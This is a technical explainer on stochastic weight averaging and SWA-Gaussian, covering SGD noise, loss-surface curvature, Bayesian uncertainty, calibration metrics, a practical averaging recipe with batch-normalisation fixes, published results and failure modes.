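# Stochastic weight averaging and SWA-Gaussian: averaging a training run, and estimating uncertainty from it

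## Background: noisy training and uncertain predictions

Training a neural network passes through a long sequence of weight settings and ordinarily keeps the last one. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) instead keeps the mean of many settings from late in the run, and the network with those mean weights usually predicts better on new data. SWA-Gaussian (SWAG) also records how the weights spread around their mean, draws new networks from a bell-shaped distribution with that mean and spread, and averages their predictions to better estimate how uncertain each prediction is. Both methods depend on the noise in training.

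### Training by noisy steps

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 had about 60 million of them, according to the review *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016), and turned a 224-by-224-pixel picture into a score for each of 1,000 categories. Let $w$ be the list of all $d$ weights. The loss $\ell_i(w)$ measures how bad the network's answer is on the $i$-th of $N$ training examples, and training tries to lower the average loss $L(w)$.

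The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one per weight, and a step against the gradient goes downhill. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that slope from a random batch of $B$ examples:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \nabla \ell_i(w_t)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. An iterate is the full set of weights after a step. An epoch is one pass through all $N$ examples, so 50,000 examples in batches of 100 make 500 steps per epoch. Small batches save computation because real data contain a good deal of repetition. In the extreme case of a training set made of ten copies of a smaller set, the full gradient would take ten times as much computation as the gradient on the smaller set and be no better.

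Most practitioners add momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. With $g_t$ for the batch gradient and $\beta$ for the fraction carried over, often 0.9, the update becomes

$$v_{t+1} = \beta v_t - \eta g_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + v_{t+1}$$

With momentum, the steps build up when the gradient keeps pointing the same way, and at $\beta = 0.9$ they can reach ten times their length without momentum. They partly cancel when the gradient flips back and forth.

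A batch gradient equals the gradient over the whole training set on average, but any single one almost always differs from it. The same review retells an example from Bertsekas that shows how this affects training. A network has a single weight, and each training example's loss is a parabola in that weight. The lowest points of the parabolas are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so the average loss is lowest at 0. A weight that starts far to the left moves right whichever example SGD draws. Once the weight is between −1 and 1, it is in a "region of confusion", where the next example may well move it away from 0.

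For parabolas of the form $\tfrac12 (w - a_i)^2$ the size of the effect is easy to work out. A step on one example moves the weight a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards that example's own lowest point $a_i$. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of those points (here 1/3), the variance of the weight around 0 settles at

$$V = \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{B\,(2-\eta)}$$

With one example per batch and $\eta = 0.1$, the weight keeps wandering with a standard deviation of about 0.13, however long the run lasts. Lowering $\eta$ to 0.01 reduces the standard deviation to about 0.04, but closing 99% of the initial distance then takes 458 steps instead of 44. Real networks behave in much the same way. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) describes SGD at a constant learning rate as first moving towards an optimum and then bouncing around it. The long-run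 distribution of the weights is called the stationary distribution of SGD. Under the paper's simplifying assumptions, its variance is proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the batch size, as in the one-weight case.

The usual remedy is a learning-rate schedule that starts high, so the weights can move far, and ends low, to reduce the noise. For example, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, trained a 110-layer image network and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 250 and 375. A cyclical schedule repeatedly lowers the rate and then jumps back up. Another remedy is to keep the rate fairly high and average the weights from different points in training.

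### The shape of the loss near a solution

With only two weights, we can picture the loss as the height of a landscape and a trained network as a point near the floor of a valley. A basin is a connected region of low loss around one such solution. The loss rarely rises equally fast in every direction. Suppose it is $50w_1^2 + 0.5w_2^2$. Moving 0.1 from the minimum along the first weight, the sharp direction, raises the loss by 0.5, while moving the same distance along the second, the flat direction, raises it by 0.005.

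The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, holds this information for any number of weights. Near a minimum $w^*$,

$$L(w) \approx L(w^*) + \tfrac12 (w-w^*)^\top H\,(w-w^*)$$

In the example $H$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Now turn the same valley by 45 degrees:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 50.5 & 49.5 \\ 49.5 & 50.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Changing either weight alone by 0.1 now increases the loss by about 0.25, so neither weight looks flat any more. But raising one while lowering the other by the same amount still barely changes the loss. The eigenvectors of $H$ point across and along the valley, and its eigenvalues, still 100 and 1, are the curvatures in those directions. The sharpest direction also limits the learning rate. In this valley, plain gradient descent with a rate above 2/100 overshoots the floor by more at every step.

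The full Hessian of a network with 60 million weights has 3.6 quadrillion entries, too many to write down, so researchers plot slices of the loss surface instead. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) did this in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, which introduced SWA. They took planes through three sets of weights and evaluated the network at a grid of points on each plane. They found the final weights of ordinary SGD near the edge of a wide flat region, with a steep climb close by, so the loss surface there is less regular than a parabola.

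Fort and colleagues found in 2020 that networks started from different random weights end in different basins, with high-loss barriers between them. Earlier work, cited by Izmailov and colleagues, had shown that curved paths can avoid such barriers and connect separately trained solutions with hardly any change in loss. A single training run normally finishes in one basin, and both SWA and SWAG work inside it.

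### Uncertainty about the weights and noise in the data

A classifier's prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. The first is noise in the data, called aleatoric uncertainty. A smudged digit may be a 1 or a 7, for example, and more training data will not settle which. The second is uncertainty about the weights, called epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. If an animal is absent from the training set, many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well but give different answers for a photograph of that animal. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, that the line between the two is partly a choice, because the same variation can fall on either side depending on the kind of model and the inputs it receives.

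Bayesian statistics handles uncertainty about the weights by giving every setting of them a probability. The prior $p(w)$ is the distribution before seeing any data, often a preference for small weights. The posterior $p(w \mid \mathcal{D})$ is the distribution after seeing the data $\mathcal{D}$, and Bayes' rule makes it proportional to the prior times the probability that the network with weights $w$ assigns to the observed labels. To predict, one averages over the posterior instead of picking a single setting:

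$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s)$$

This is the Bayesian model average. In practice, people compute it with the sum on the right, using $S$ networks drawn from the posterior or an approximation of it. Suppose two networks are equally probable. On a familiar picture they give "cat" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.97, which average to 0.96. On an unfamiliar one, each network is still confident but they disagree, giving 0.95 and 0.15, so the average drops to 0.55.

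The usual stand-in is a Gaussian. In one dimension this is the bell curve, with a mean and a variance. In $d$ dimensions the mean is a vector, and a $d \times d$ covariance matrix replaces the variance. Each diagonal entry is the variance of one weight, and each off-diagonal entry measures how two weights vary together. The link to the loss surface is direct. If the loss is minus the log probability of the labels plus the prior's share, the posterior is proportional to $e^{-N L(w)}$, so near a minimum it is roughly a Gaussian with covariance $\tfrac1N H^{-1}$. It is wide where the loss is flat and narrow where the loss is sharp. For the tilted valley,

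$$H^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.505 & -0.495 \\ -0.495 & 0.505 \end{pmatrix}$$

Dropping the off-diagonal entries saves a lot of memory, but here it makes the variance the same in every direction. That variance is about fifty times too large across the valley and half as large as it should be along it.

A low-rank matrix is a compromise between the full covariance matrix and its diagonal. The rank of a covariance matrix is the number of independent directions in which it has any spread. For 60 million weights, a rank-20 matrix needs 20 vectors, or 1.2 billion numbers, while the full matrix needs quadrillions. SWAG combines a diagonal part with a low-rank part.

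### Scoring a probability

Accuracy is the fraction of answers a network gets right, regardless of its confidence. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of minus the log probability that the network gave to the correct answer, so lower is better. Suppose two models each answer nine out of ten yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.9 every time, and its NLL is 0.325. Model B gives 0.999 every time, and its NLL is 0.692. Model B's extra confidence improves its NLL slightly on the nine questions it gets right but worsens it much more on the tenth, where it gave the correct answer a probability of only 0.001. Model B is accurate but so overconfident that its NLL is barely better than the 0.693 it would get by giving every answer a probability of 0.5.

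Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is a proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true probabilities achieve the best expected score. It measures accuracy and calibration together, so a poor NLL could come from either or both.

Expected calibration error (ECE) looks at confidence alone. A model is calibrated if, of all the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8, 80% turn out correct. To estimate the departure from this, one sorts $n$ predictions into bins by confidence and takes the weighted average of the gaps:

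$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

where $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$. If 60 predictions have confidence 0.95 and 85% of them are correct, while 40 have confidence 0.60 and 65% are correct, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Model A above has an ECE of 0 and Model B one of 0.099. The measure has weaknesses. It changes with the choice of bins, and a model that answers 0.5 to every question in a balanced yes-or-no test gets a perfect 0 while being useless. That is why careful comparisons report NLL as well.

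Real networks have shown the same kind of overconfidence as Model B. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.53% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, against 4.85% for a much older, less accurate five-layer network. They also saw the problem develop during training. In a run with a close variant of the deep network, test error fell from 29% to 27% after the first cut in the learning rate, but NLL on the same images got worse, so classification improved while the predicted probabilities deteriorated. This finding about the networks of 2017 has not held up as a general rule. Gillis and Trappenberg, citing *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), note that newer designs are often better calibrated straight after training.

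### The rival methods

*Deep ensembles.* In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed training several networks, five by default, from independent random starting weights and averaging their predicted probabilities. The networks can end up in different basins of the loss, but each one requires a full training run.

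The Laplace approximation takes one trained network and centers a Gaussian on its weights, with the inverse of the loss's Hessian (its curvature) at those weights as the covariance. Since the full Hessian is infeasible to compute, practical versions keep only its diagonal, a compressed block for each layer, or the block for the last layer alone.

*Temperature scaling* divides a classifier's raw class scores by a single number before converting them into probabilities. The number is chosen to give the lowest NLL on held-out data. The scaling doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. Guo and colleagues used it to reduce the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%.

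### From Ruppert to SWAG

Averaging iterates is much older than deep learning. SGD tends to oscillate around a minimum, so averaging is an obvious thing to try. Early attempts gave disappointing results because they used the classical schedule, in which the learning rate at step $k$ shrinks like $1/k$. David Ruppert in 1988, and Boris Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky in 1992, made averaging work by letting the rate shrink more slowly, like $1/k^a$ with $a$ between ½ and 1.

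Their results concern convex problems, where the loss is a single bowl. If the bowl curves upwards in every direction, the last iterate's expected squared distance from the minimum falls only like $1/k^a$, while the average's falls like $1/k$. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* adds that in certain cases no rescaling of the steps can improve even the constant in front of the $1/k$ rate. In those cases, averaging has much the same effect as knowing the Hessian, but doesn't require computing it.

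Neural networks have no such guarantee, because their loss is not convex, and for a long time plain averaging was rare in training them. Some practitioners kept an exponential moving average, in which older iterates count for less and less, while lowering the learning rate. Izmailov and colleagues found that this performed about as well as ordinary SGD. Their 2018 method, SWA, instead uses a constant or cyclical learning rate, so that training keeps reaching different weights, and averages all the saved iterates equally.

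Maddox, Garipov and colleagues introduced SWAG in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2019). The group included four of the five people who wrote the SWA paper. SWAG keeps the SWA mean, estimates a covariance from the same iterates, and treats the resulting Gaussian as an approximate posterior. It then draws networks from this posterior for a Bayesian model average.

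## How to average the weights of a training run

SWA changes only the last part of an ordinary training run. Izmailov and colleagues set its length relative to the training budget, the number of epochs after which ordinary SGD stops improving. To finish within one budget, the steps are:

1. Train as usual for about 75% of the budget, then stop, although the learning rate has not finished falling.
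2. Continue from those weights with a constant learning rate, or one that cycles.
3. Take a snapshot of the weights at the end of every epoch (constant rate) or at the lowest rate in every cycle (cyclical rate).
4. Add each snapshot to a running mean.
5. When training ends, run the training data once through the network with the mean weights to recompute its batch-normalisation statistics, if it uses any.

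With $\bar w_n$ for the mean of the first $n$ snapshots and $w$ for the next one, the update in step 4 is

$$\bar w_{n+1} = \frac{n\,\bar w_n + w}{n+1} = \bar w_n + \frac{w - \bar w_n}{n+1}$$

If one weight has the values 0.9, 1.3 and 0.8 in three successive snapshots, its running mean goes from 0.9 to 1.1 to 1.0. Every snapshot counts equally, and the computer needs to store only the current mean. The mean doesn't affect training, because SGD continues from its own latest weights.

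In the cyclical version, the learning rate falls in a straight line from $\eta_1$ to $\eta_2$ over $c$ steps and then jumps straight back to $\eta_1$. At step $i$ it is

$$\eta(i) = (1 - t(i))\,\eta_1 + t(i)\,\eta_2, \qquad t(i) = \frac{1}{c}\bigl(((i-1) \bmod c) + 1\bigr)$$

For one network, Izmailov and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.001 over each three-epoch cycle. With 500 steps per epoch, the rate is about 0.025 at step 750 and 0.001 at step 1,500, when the snapshot is due. At step 1,501 it is back near 0.05. Earlier cyclical schedules raised the rate gradually, but Izmailov and colleagues chose a sudden jump because they cared more about reaching new weights than about the accuracy of each snapshot.

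Implementations differ in whether they include the weights from step 1 in the average. The 2018 algorithm counts them as the first snapshot. The averaging class in PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, ignores them and starts with a copy of the first snapshot the user passes to it. The difference hardly matters with forty later snapshots, but with four, the weights from step 1 would make up a fifth of the average.

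### Recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep activations (the outputs of individual units) on a steady scale. During training, such a layer subtracts each activation's mean over the current batch, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. At test time there may be only one image, so the layer uses means and standard deviations it recorded during training.

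Those records describe the networks that SGD passed through. PyTorch (2019) pointed out, in a blog post introducing its first SWA code, that the averaged network never processed a batch during training. It therefore has no records of its own. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.swa_utils* shows that by default the averaged network receives a copy of the latest training network's records, which are wrong for it.

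This error can compound from layer to layer. Suppose that in every layer of a plain ten-layer network, half the variance of the activations comes from noise in the latest weights, and that averaging removes this noise. The first layer's activations then have only 0.71 times the recorded standard deviation, so dividing by the recorded value leaves them too small. The second layer receives these smaller inputs and shrinks them by another factor of 0.71. After ten layers, the activations vary from image to image by only 3% of the proper amount. The output then depends mostly on the learned shifts, which are the same for every image, so the network gives almost the same answer to all of them and its accuracy is as poor as a failed run's, even if the averaged weights are excellent.

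PyTorch's function `update_bn` recomputes the batch-normalisation statistics in one pass through the training data. It clears the old statistics, runs the data through the averaged network without changing any weights, and records the plain average of the statistics over all batches. It accepts batches that are tensors (arrays of numbers) or lists whose first item is the input. For data in other formats, users have to write the pass by hand. If the network has no batch-normalisation layers, the function does nothing.

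PyTorch also has a `use_buffers` option that averages the recorded statistics along with the weights, which avoids the extra pass. Its documentation recommends testing which approach works better on the problem at hand. The option would not help in the ten-layer example, because every snapshot's recorded standard deviation includes the noise that averaging removes from the weights.

### When to start

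Starting to average earlier gives more snapshots over a longer stretch of training, but risks including weights from before SGD reached a good region. Izmailov and colleagues started at about 75% of the budget for three of their five small-image networks. For the other two, they spent the full budget on ordinary training and ran SWA afterwards. This takes more compute, but it also works for a network that someone else has already trained.

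Software defaults and examples vary in when they start averaging. The worked example in PyTorch's *torch.optim* documentation trains for 300 epochs and starts averaging at epoch 160, a little over halfway. PyTorch Lightning, a package built on PyTorch, starts at 80% of the run by default, according to Lightning AI's *Source code for pytorch_lightning.callbacks.stochastic_weight_avg*.

Newer evidence favours a much shorter window when the learning rate is falling. In *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025) added averaging to well-tuned training runs on seven tasks, including translation, speech recognition and medical imaging. They kept the falling learning rate and averaged only the most recent snapshots. A window of about 1% of the run reached a target score fastest. Much shorter or much longer windows reduced the gain, though a broad range did well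 on most tasks. SWA's 25% window is consistent with this, because at a constant rate old snapshots are about as good as new ones once SGD has settled, whereas under a falling rate they come from a noisier stage of training.

### Which learning rate

The learning rate in the averaging phase determines how far apart the snapshots are. Izmailov and colleagues compared eight schedules on ResNet-164, a 164-layer image network, trained on CIFAR-100. All eight started from the same weights, saved after 125 epochs of ordinary training. Four used constant rates of 0.1, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001. The other four used five-epoch cycles, in which the rate fell to a hundredth of its top value. The top values ranged from 0.1 to 0.005.

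Higher constant learning rates generally brought the average to a low test error in fewer epochs. In the experiments, the best results usually came from a rate between the highest and lowest values of the ordinary schedule. The experiments with ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100 used 0.05. The ordinary schedule starts at 0.1 and falls to about 0.038 by 75% of the training budget, so switching to SWA at that point raises the rate slightly. VGG-16 and Wide ResNet used 0.01, which is lower than the ordinary rate at that point. No single value suits every network, so it is worth doing a small search for the rate.

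A constant learning rate is simpler and lets SGD move through the good region faster, but each snapshot is less accurate because SGD is always taking fairly large steps. With a cyclical rate, SGD makes one large move and then spends the rest of the cycle improving the weights it has reached. This produces much better snapshots, but fewer of them for the same computation. Cycles make the most sense when there is time for only a few snapshots, or when the snapshots must also work well as separate networks.

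The learning rate for SWA is usually set to a "high constant value", according to PyTorch's documentation. PyTorch's *SWALR* scheduler avoids a sudden change by moving the rate to its new value gradually, over ten epochs by default. If averaging starts at the same time, as in PyTorch's example, the average includes snapshots from those ten epochs.

It is unclear whether a high learning rate is an advantage in itself. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) cites a 2023 study of language models by Sanyal and colleagues, which found that averaging helped more when the learning rate was high and the snapshots were well spaced. Ajroldi and colleagues looked for the same effect of the learning rate on final scores but did not find it.

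### How far apart, and how many

Two snapshots taken one step apart are nearly identical, so the second adds little. How quickly the correlation between snapshots fades depends on the direction. For plain SGD on a parabola with curvature $\lambda$, the correlation between iterates $k$ steps apart is $(1-\eta\lambda)^k$. With a learning rate of 0.05 and an epoch of 500 steps, the correlation after one epoch is practically zero where the curvature is 1, but still 0.975 where it is 0.001. One snapshot per epoch is therefore enough to average out the noise in sharp directions, but in very flat ones even fifty epochs give only a few independent values.

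Taking snapshots more often than once per epoch doesn't harm the average and adds little overhead. The 2019 PyTorch post mentions follow-up work that averaged weights several times within each epoch, which can reach a good solution sooner. Wide spacing matters more when each snapshot takes up disk space or the total number has to stay small.

If the snapshots are independent, the variance of the noise in their mean is proportional to $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of snapshots. Averaging ten snapshots removes 90% of the variance and averaging forty removes 97.5%, so most of the benefit comes from the first ten. Izmailov and colleagues averaged about 37 snapshots of ResNet-164 within one training budget and ten of each ImageNet network. They had only a handful for another network because each cycle lasted 100 epochs.

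Some recent work still averages only a few snapshots. *GraphCast-Mamba* (2026), a study of corrections to a weather-forecasting network, averages four or seven. In *SeWA*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed spacing with an algorithm that learns which late snapshots to include, because the results of SWA and similar methods depend heavily on tuning. They found that a few well-chosen snapshots were enough.

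### Memory and time

SWA needs one extra copy of the weights during training. For a network with 60 million weights stored in four bytes each, that is 240 megabytes. Izmailov and colleagues put the increase in memory use at around 10% even for large networks, because activations usually take up far more memory than weights. Users short of GPU memory can keep the copy elsewhere, and Lightning puts it in main memory by default. The finished network is the same size and speed as one trained without SWA.

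Updating the running mean takes one weighted sum per snapshot. SGD does a similar amount of arithmetic as a small part of every step, and an epoch has hundreds of steps, so the added time is negligible. The normalisation pass takes longer, but it computes no gradients. If that makes it take about a third as long as a training epoch, it adds roughly 0.2% to the time of a 150-epoch run.

Some people prefer to save every snapshot and average them after training, so they can try several starting points and spacings without training again. For the 60-million-weight network, 37 snapshots take up about 9 gigabytes of disk.

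### What the 2018 experiments found

Izmailov and colleagues tested SWA on the image networks of the time. The table gives the mean test accuracy over three runs, in per cent, on CIFAR-100 and the ten-class CIFAR-10. The number after each network's name is its training budget in epochs.

| Data and network | Ordinary SGD | SWA, 1 budget | SWA, 1.25 budgets | SWA, 1.5 budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
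| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 (200) | 72.55 | 73.91 | 74.17 | 74.27 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-164 (150) | 78.49 | 79.77 | 80.18 | 80.35 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet-28-10 (200) | 80.82 | 81.46 | 81.91 | 82.15 |
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet-272 (300) | 83.41 | – | 83.93 | 84.16 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 (200) | 93.25 | 93.59 | 93.70 | 93.64 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-164 (150) | 95.28 | 95.56 | 95.77 | 95.83 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-28-10 (200) | 96.18 | 96.45 | 96.64 | 96.79 |
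| CIFAR-10, Shake-Shake-2x64d (1800) | 96.93 | – | 97.16 | 97.12 |

The fairest comparison between SWA and ordinary SGD is at one budget, where both train for the same number of epochs. There SWA raised the accuracy of ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100 from 78.49% to 79.77%, which removes about 6% of the errors. At 1.5 budgets, SWA reached 80.35%. The longer runs use more computation, but by the definition of the budget, ordinary SGD would not have improved with more epochs. Repeated runs of the same method typically differed by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points, so the CIFAR-100 gains are larger than this variation, but some of the differences between 1.25 and 1.5 budgets are not.

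On ImageNet, Izmailov and colleagues took three pretrained networks and ran SWA for ten more epochs, lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.00001 within each epoch. Accuracy rose from 76.15% to 76.97% for ResNet-50, from 78.31% to 78.94% for ResNet-152, and from 77.65% to 78.44% for DenseNet-161. Most of the gain came in the first five epochs. These results are weaker evidence for averaging than the CIFAR ones because the baselines did not get the ten extra epochs, which might have produced part of the improvement without averaging.

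Weight averaging can work even without learning-rate decay. Izmailov and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 from random weights for 300 epochs at a fixed learning rate of 0.05, and averaged the weights at the end of each epoch from epoch 140 on. The individual snapshots stayed at about 65% accuracy, but their average reached 81.7%, so poor snapshots can still produce a good average. Ordinary training for 200 epochs reached 80.82%, and SWA after a normal start reached 82.15%, also in 300 epochs. The group recommends the normal start because it is faster and more stable.

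SWA both changes the learning rate and averages the weights, so either could cause a gain. Guo, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Stochastic Weight Averaging Revisited*, separated the two in experiments with about a dozen network designs and a dozen datasets of images, graphs and text. They found that averaging reduced the variance left by SGD's noise but did not always lead to a wider region of low loss.

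Later comparisons suggest that gains above one percentage point are not typical. *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (Kaddour, Silva and colleagues, 2022) covered 42 tasks in vision, language and graph data and found that the benefit depended on the dataset and the network design. On the seven tasks that Ajroldi and colleagues tested, combining averaging with a falling learning rate always matched or slightly improved the best validation score, but the improvement was notable only in translation.

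### How averaging fails

The basic check is to compare the averaged network on held-out data with the last snapshot and with a network from an ordinary run of the same length. If the averaged network performs close to random guessing, the first thing to check is the normalisation statistics, though other failures are harder to recognise.

An average that starts before SGD has settled includes early, bad weights. Suppose one weight is 10 away from its best value at the first snapshot, and that distance halves with each later snapshot. After 20 snapshots, the last one is only 0.00002 away, but the mean is off by 1.0 because every snapshot counts equally. Dropping the first five reduces the error to 0.04. Sapkota, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Averaging in Link Prediction*, saw this in networks that predict missing facts in a database: when they trained for too few epochs, the average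 fitted the data less well than the latest weights did. When this happens, the average scores below its recent snapshots but keeps improving as training goes on. Starting the average later or training longer fixes the problem.

Averaging early can still be useful if you want a better network before training ends. Guo, Jin and Liu proposed a periodic form of SWA that did much better than the underlying SGD early in training. That gain is over a partly trained network, so it isn't a reason to keep early snapshots in the final average.

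If the learning rate is too small, the average is almost identical to the last snapshot. In the one-weight example of the previous section, a rate of 0.001 leaves a standard deviation of only 0.013 around the minimum, so there is little noise to remove. SGD also hardly moves along the valley, so all the snapshots stay close to the point where averaging began. Over an epoch of 500 steps, it closes 39% of the distance to the minimum in directions where the curvature is 1, but only 0.5% where the curvature is 0.01. The fix is to raise the rate until individual snapshots are somewhat worse than the network at the start of the phase, while checking that their average gets better.

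Averaging snapshots from different basins can destroy a network completely. Take a tiny network with two hidden units,

$$f(x) = a_1 \max(0, b_1 x) + a_2 \max(0, b_2 x)$$

With $a = b = (1, -1)$, the network returns exactly $x$. Swapping the two units gives $a = b = (-1, 1)$, which also returns $x$. The mean of the two sets of weights is zero everywhere, so the averaged network returns 0 for every input. Large networks have a huge number of such rearrangements, and nothing makes separately trained networks order their units the same way.

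A single run at a moderate learning rate normally avoids this problem. Kaddour and colleagues measured the loss along a straight line between the SWA weights and those from ordinary training, and found no barrier in either of the two tasks they examined. They did find a high barrier between the ordinary solution and one trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser that lowers the worst loss in a small neighbourhood of the current weights. Both runs began from identical weights, so a shared starting point doesn't guarantee the absence of a barrier. Anyone who changes the optimiser mid-run, or uses a very high learning rate, can test for barriers by measuring the loss halfway between two snapshots.

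Overfitting is harder to fix, because averaging only cancels what differs between snapshots. If a training photograph of a dog is labelled "cat" and every snapshot has memorised that label, their average will most likely have memorised it too. If the validation loss was already rising when the averaging phase began, SWA may still help a little, but the mistakes that all the snapshots share will remain. It is better to start from an earlier point in the run or to strengthen the regularisation.

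Sapkota and colleagues use validation scores to choose which snapshots to include. After each epoch, their method measures the current network's validation score. If that score is better than the average's, the method discards the average and starts a new one from the current weights. Otherwise it tries adding the current weights to the average, and keeps the change only if the average's score improves. With this method you don't have to choose a starting epoch, but it requires one or two passes over the validation data per epoch.

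The rule guarantees that the average's validation score is at least as good as that of any single epoch's network. The score can still be worse than plain SWA's, although the paper states otherwise. If averaging the first two snapshots gives a slightly worse score than the first alone, the rule rejects the second, even if an average of twenty would have scored much better.

Choosing snapshots by their validation score also makes that score too optimistic, so the final network needs to be tested on data that wasn't used to choose them. *GraphCast-Mamba* chooses an averaging window by comparing forecasts for 2022, then evaluates that window on 2023.

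## Why the averaged network predicts better

Researchers have given three reasons why averaging helps. It cancels noise that SGD leaves in the weights, it moves the network from the edge of a low-loss region towards its middle, and it approximates an ensemble of the snapshots. All three can be true at once, so the question is how much of the improvement each one explains.

### Cancelling the noise

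For a single weight on a parabola, we can calculate the effect of averaging exactly. Let the loss be $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$, with curvature $\lambda$ and its minimum at 0. The batch gradient is $\lambda w + \xi$, where $\xi$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $s^2$. One step of SGD is then

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta\,\xi_t$$

Each step shrinks the distance to the minimum and adds fresh noise. Once SGD has settled, the two effects balance and the variance $V$ is the same before and after a step, so $V = (1-\eta\lambda)^2 V + \eta^2 s^2$. Solving for $V$ gives

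$$V = \frac{\eta\, s^2}{\lambda\,(2-\eta\lambda)}$$

To find the variance of a mean, solve the equation for the step for $w_t$ and average over $n$ consecutive iterates:

$$\bar w = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\xi_t \;+\; \frac{w_1 - w_{n+1}}{n\,\eta\lambda}$$

The intermediate weights have cancelled, leaving only the first and the last. The variance of the second term falls like $1/n^2$, so over a long window the first term dominates and

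$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar w) \approx \frac{s^2}{n\lambda^2}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $s^2 = 1$, a single iterate has a variance of 0.053. The mean of 1,000 iterates has a variance of about 0.001, so the typical distance to the minimum falls from 0.23 to 0.03.

The learning rate does not appear in the formula for the variance of the mean. Raising $\eta$ to 0.5 increases the variance of a single iterate sixfold, to 0.33, but the mean of 1,000 iterates still has a variance of about 0.001. This is why SWA can use a high learning rate, and why snapshots with 65% accuracy could average to a network with 81.7% accuracy.

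No method could do much better than averaging, given the same gradients. If we knew the curvature $\lambda$, we could estimate the minimum from one noisy gradient $g$ as $w - g/\lambda$, with an error variance of $s^2/\lambda^2$. The mean of $n$ such estimates has variance $s^2/(n\lambda^2)$, and averaging the weights achieves the same variance without requiring $\lambda$. Polyak and Juditsky proved in 1992 that averaging is optimal in this sense for convex problems, and Mandt and colleagues later gave a short proof by treating SGD as a continuous random process.

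If the 1,000 iterates were independent, their mean would have a variance of 0.00005, about 19 times smaller than its actual variance. But each iterate keeps 90% of the previous one's distance from the minimum, so neighbouring iterates have similar errors and averaging cancels less of them. In this example, averaging 1,000 iterates reduces the variance as much as averaging about 53 independent ones, or one for every 19 steps. In general, SGD needs about $(2-\eta\lambda)/(\eta\lambda)$ steps to produce the equivalent of one independent iterate.

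That number is much larger in flat directions. With $\lambda = 0.01$ it is 1,999 steps, which is longer than the averaging window, so the long-window formula no longer applies. In the exact calculation, averaging 1,000 iterates removes only 26% of the variance, compared with 98% when $\lambda = 1$. Averaging therefore reduces variance mainly in the sharp directions, unless the window is very long.

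Less noise also means a lower loss on new data. Suppose the test loss is a parabola with the same curvature, but with its minimum at $\delta$ instead of 0. Its expected height above that minimum is

$$\tfrac12\lambda\left(\delta^2 + \operatorname{Var}(w)\right)$$

Averaging reduces the variance and leaves $\delta^2$ unchanged, so it helps however far apart the two minima are. The improvement here can't come from finding a flatter region, because a parabola has the same curvature everywhere.

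### From the edge to the middle

A single noisy weight is sometimes close to the minimum by chance, but a network with a million noisy weights almost never is. If each weight has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the network's distance from the minimum is 10, give or take 0.007. Izmailov and colleagues therefore picture the noisy iterates as lying on the surface of a high-dimensional ellipsoid, with their average inside it. The mean of ten independent iterates would be only 3.2 from the minimum.

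The flatness explanation adds a reason why a network in the middle of the flat region should do better on new data. Suppose the training loss is zero between −1 and 1 and rises by 10 per unit of distance outside that range. SGD stops at 0.95, where the training loss is zero. The test loss has the same shape but is shifted 0.3 to the left, so its flat part ends at 0.7 and the test loss at 0.95 is 2.5. A network at 0 would have a test loss of zero for any shift of up to 1 in either direction. This argument assumes that the test loss is shifted relative to the training loss, and that the loss is much flatter inside the region than outside it.

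An older justification comes from information theory. If the loss barely changes around a solution, one can store its weights at low precision, so the solution takes fewer bits to describe and should overfit less.

Izmailov and colleagues looked for this shape in ResNet-164, trained on CIFAR-100. Starting from the SWA weights and from the weights of ordinary SGD, they moved in ten random directions and measured the training loss and test error along the way. Both rose much more slowly around the SWA weights. At the starting points, the SGD network had a slightly lower training loss, while the SWA network had a lower test error. (One sentence in section 3.4 of the paper gives the SGD network the lower test error, by 1.5%. This is a slip, since the next paragraph and the accuracy results both put SWA ahead.)

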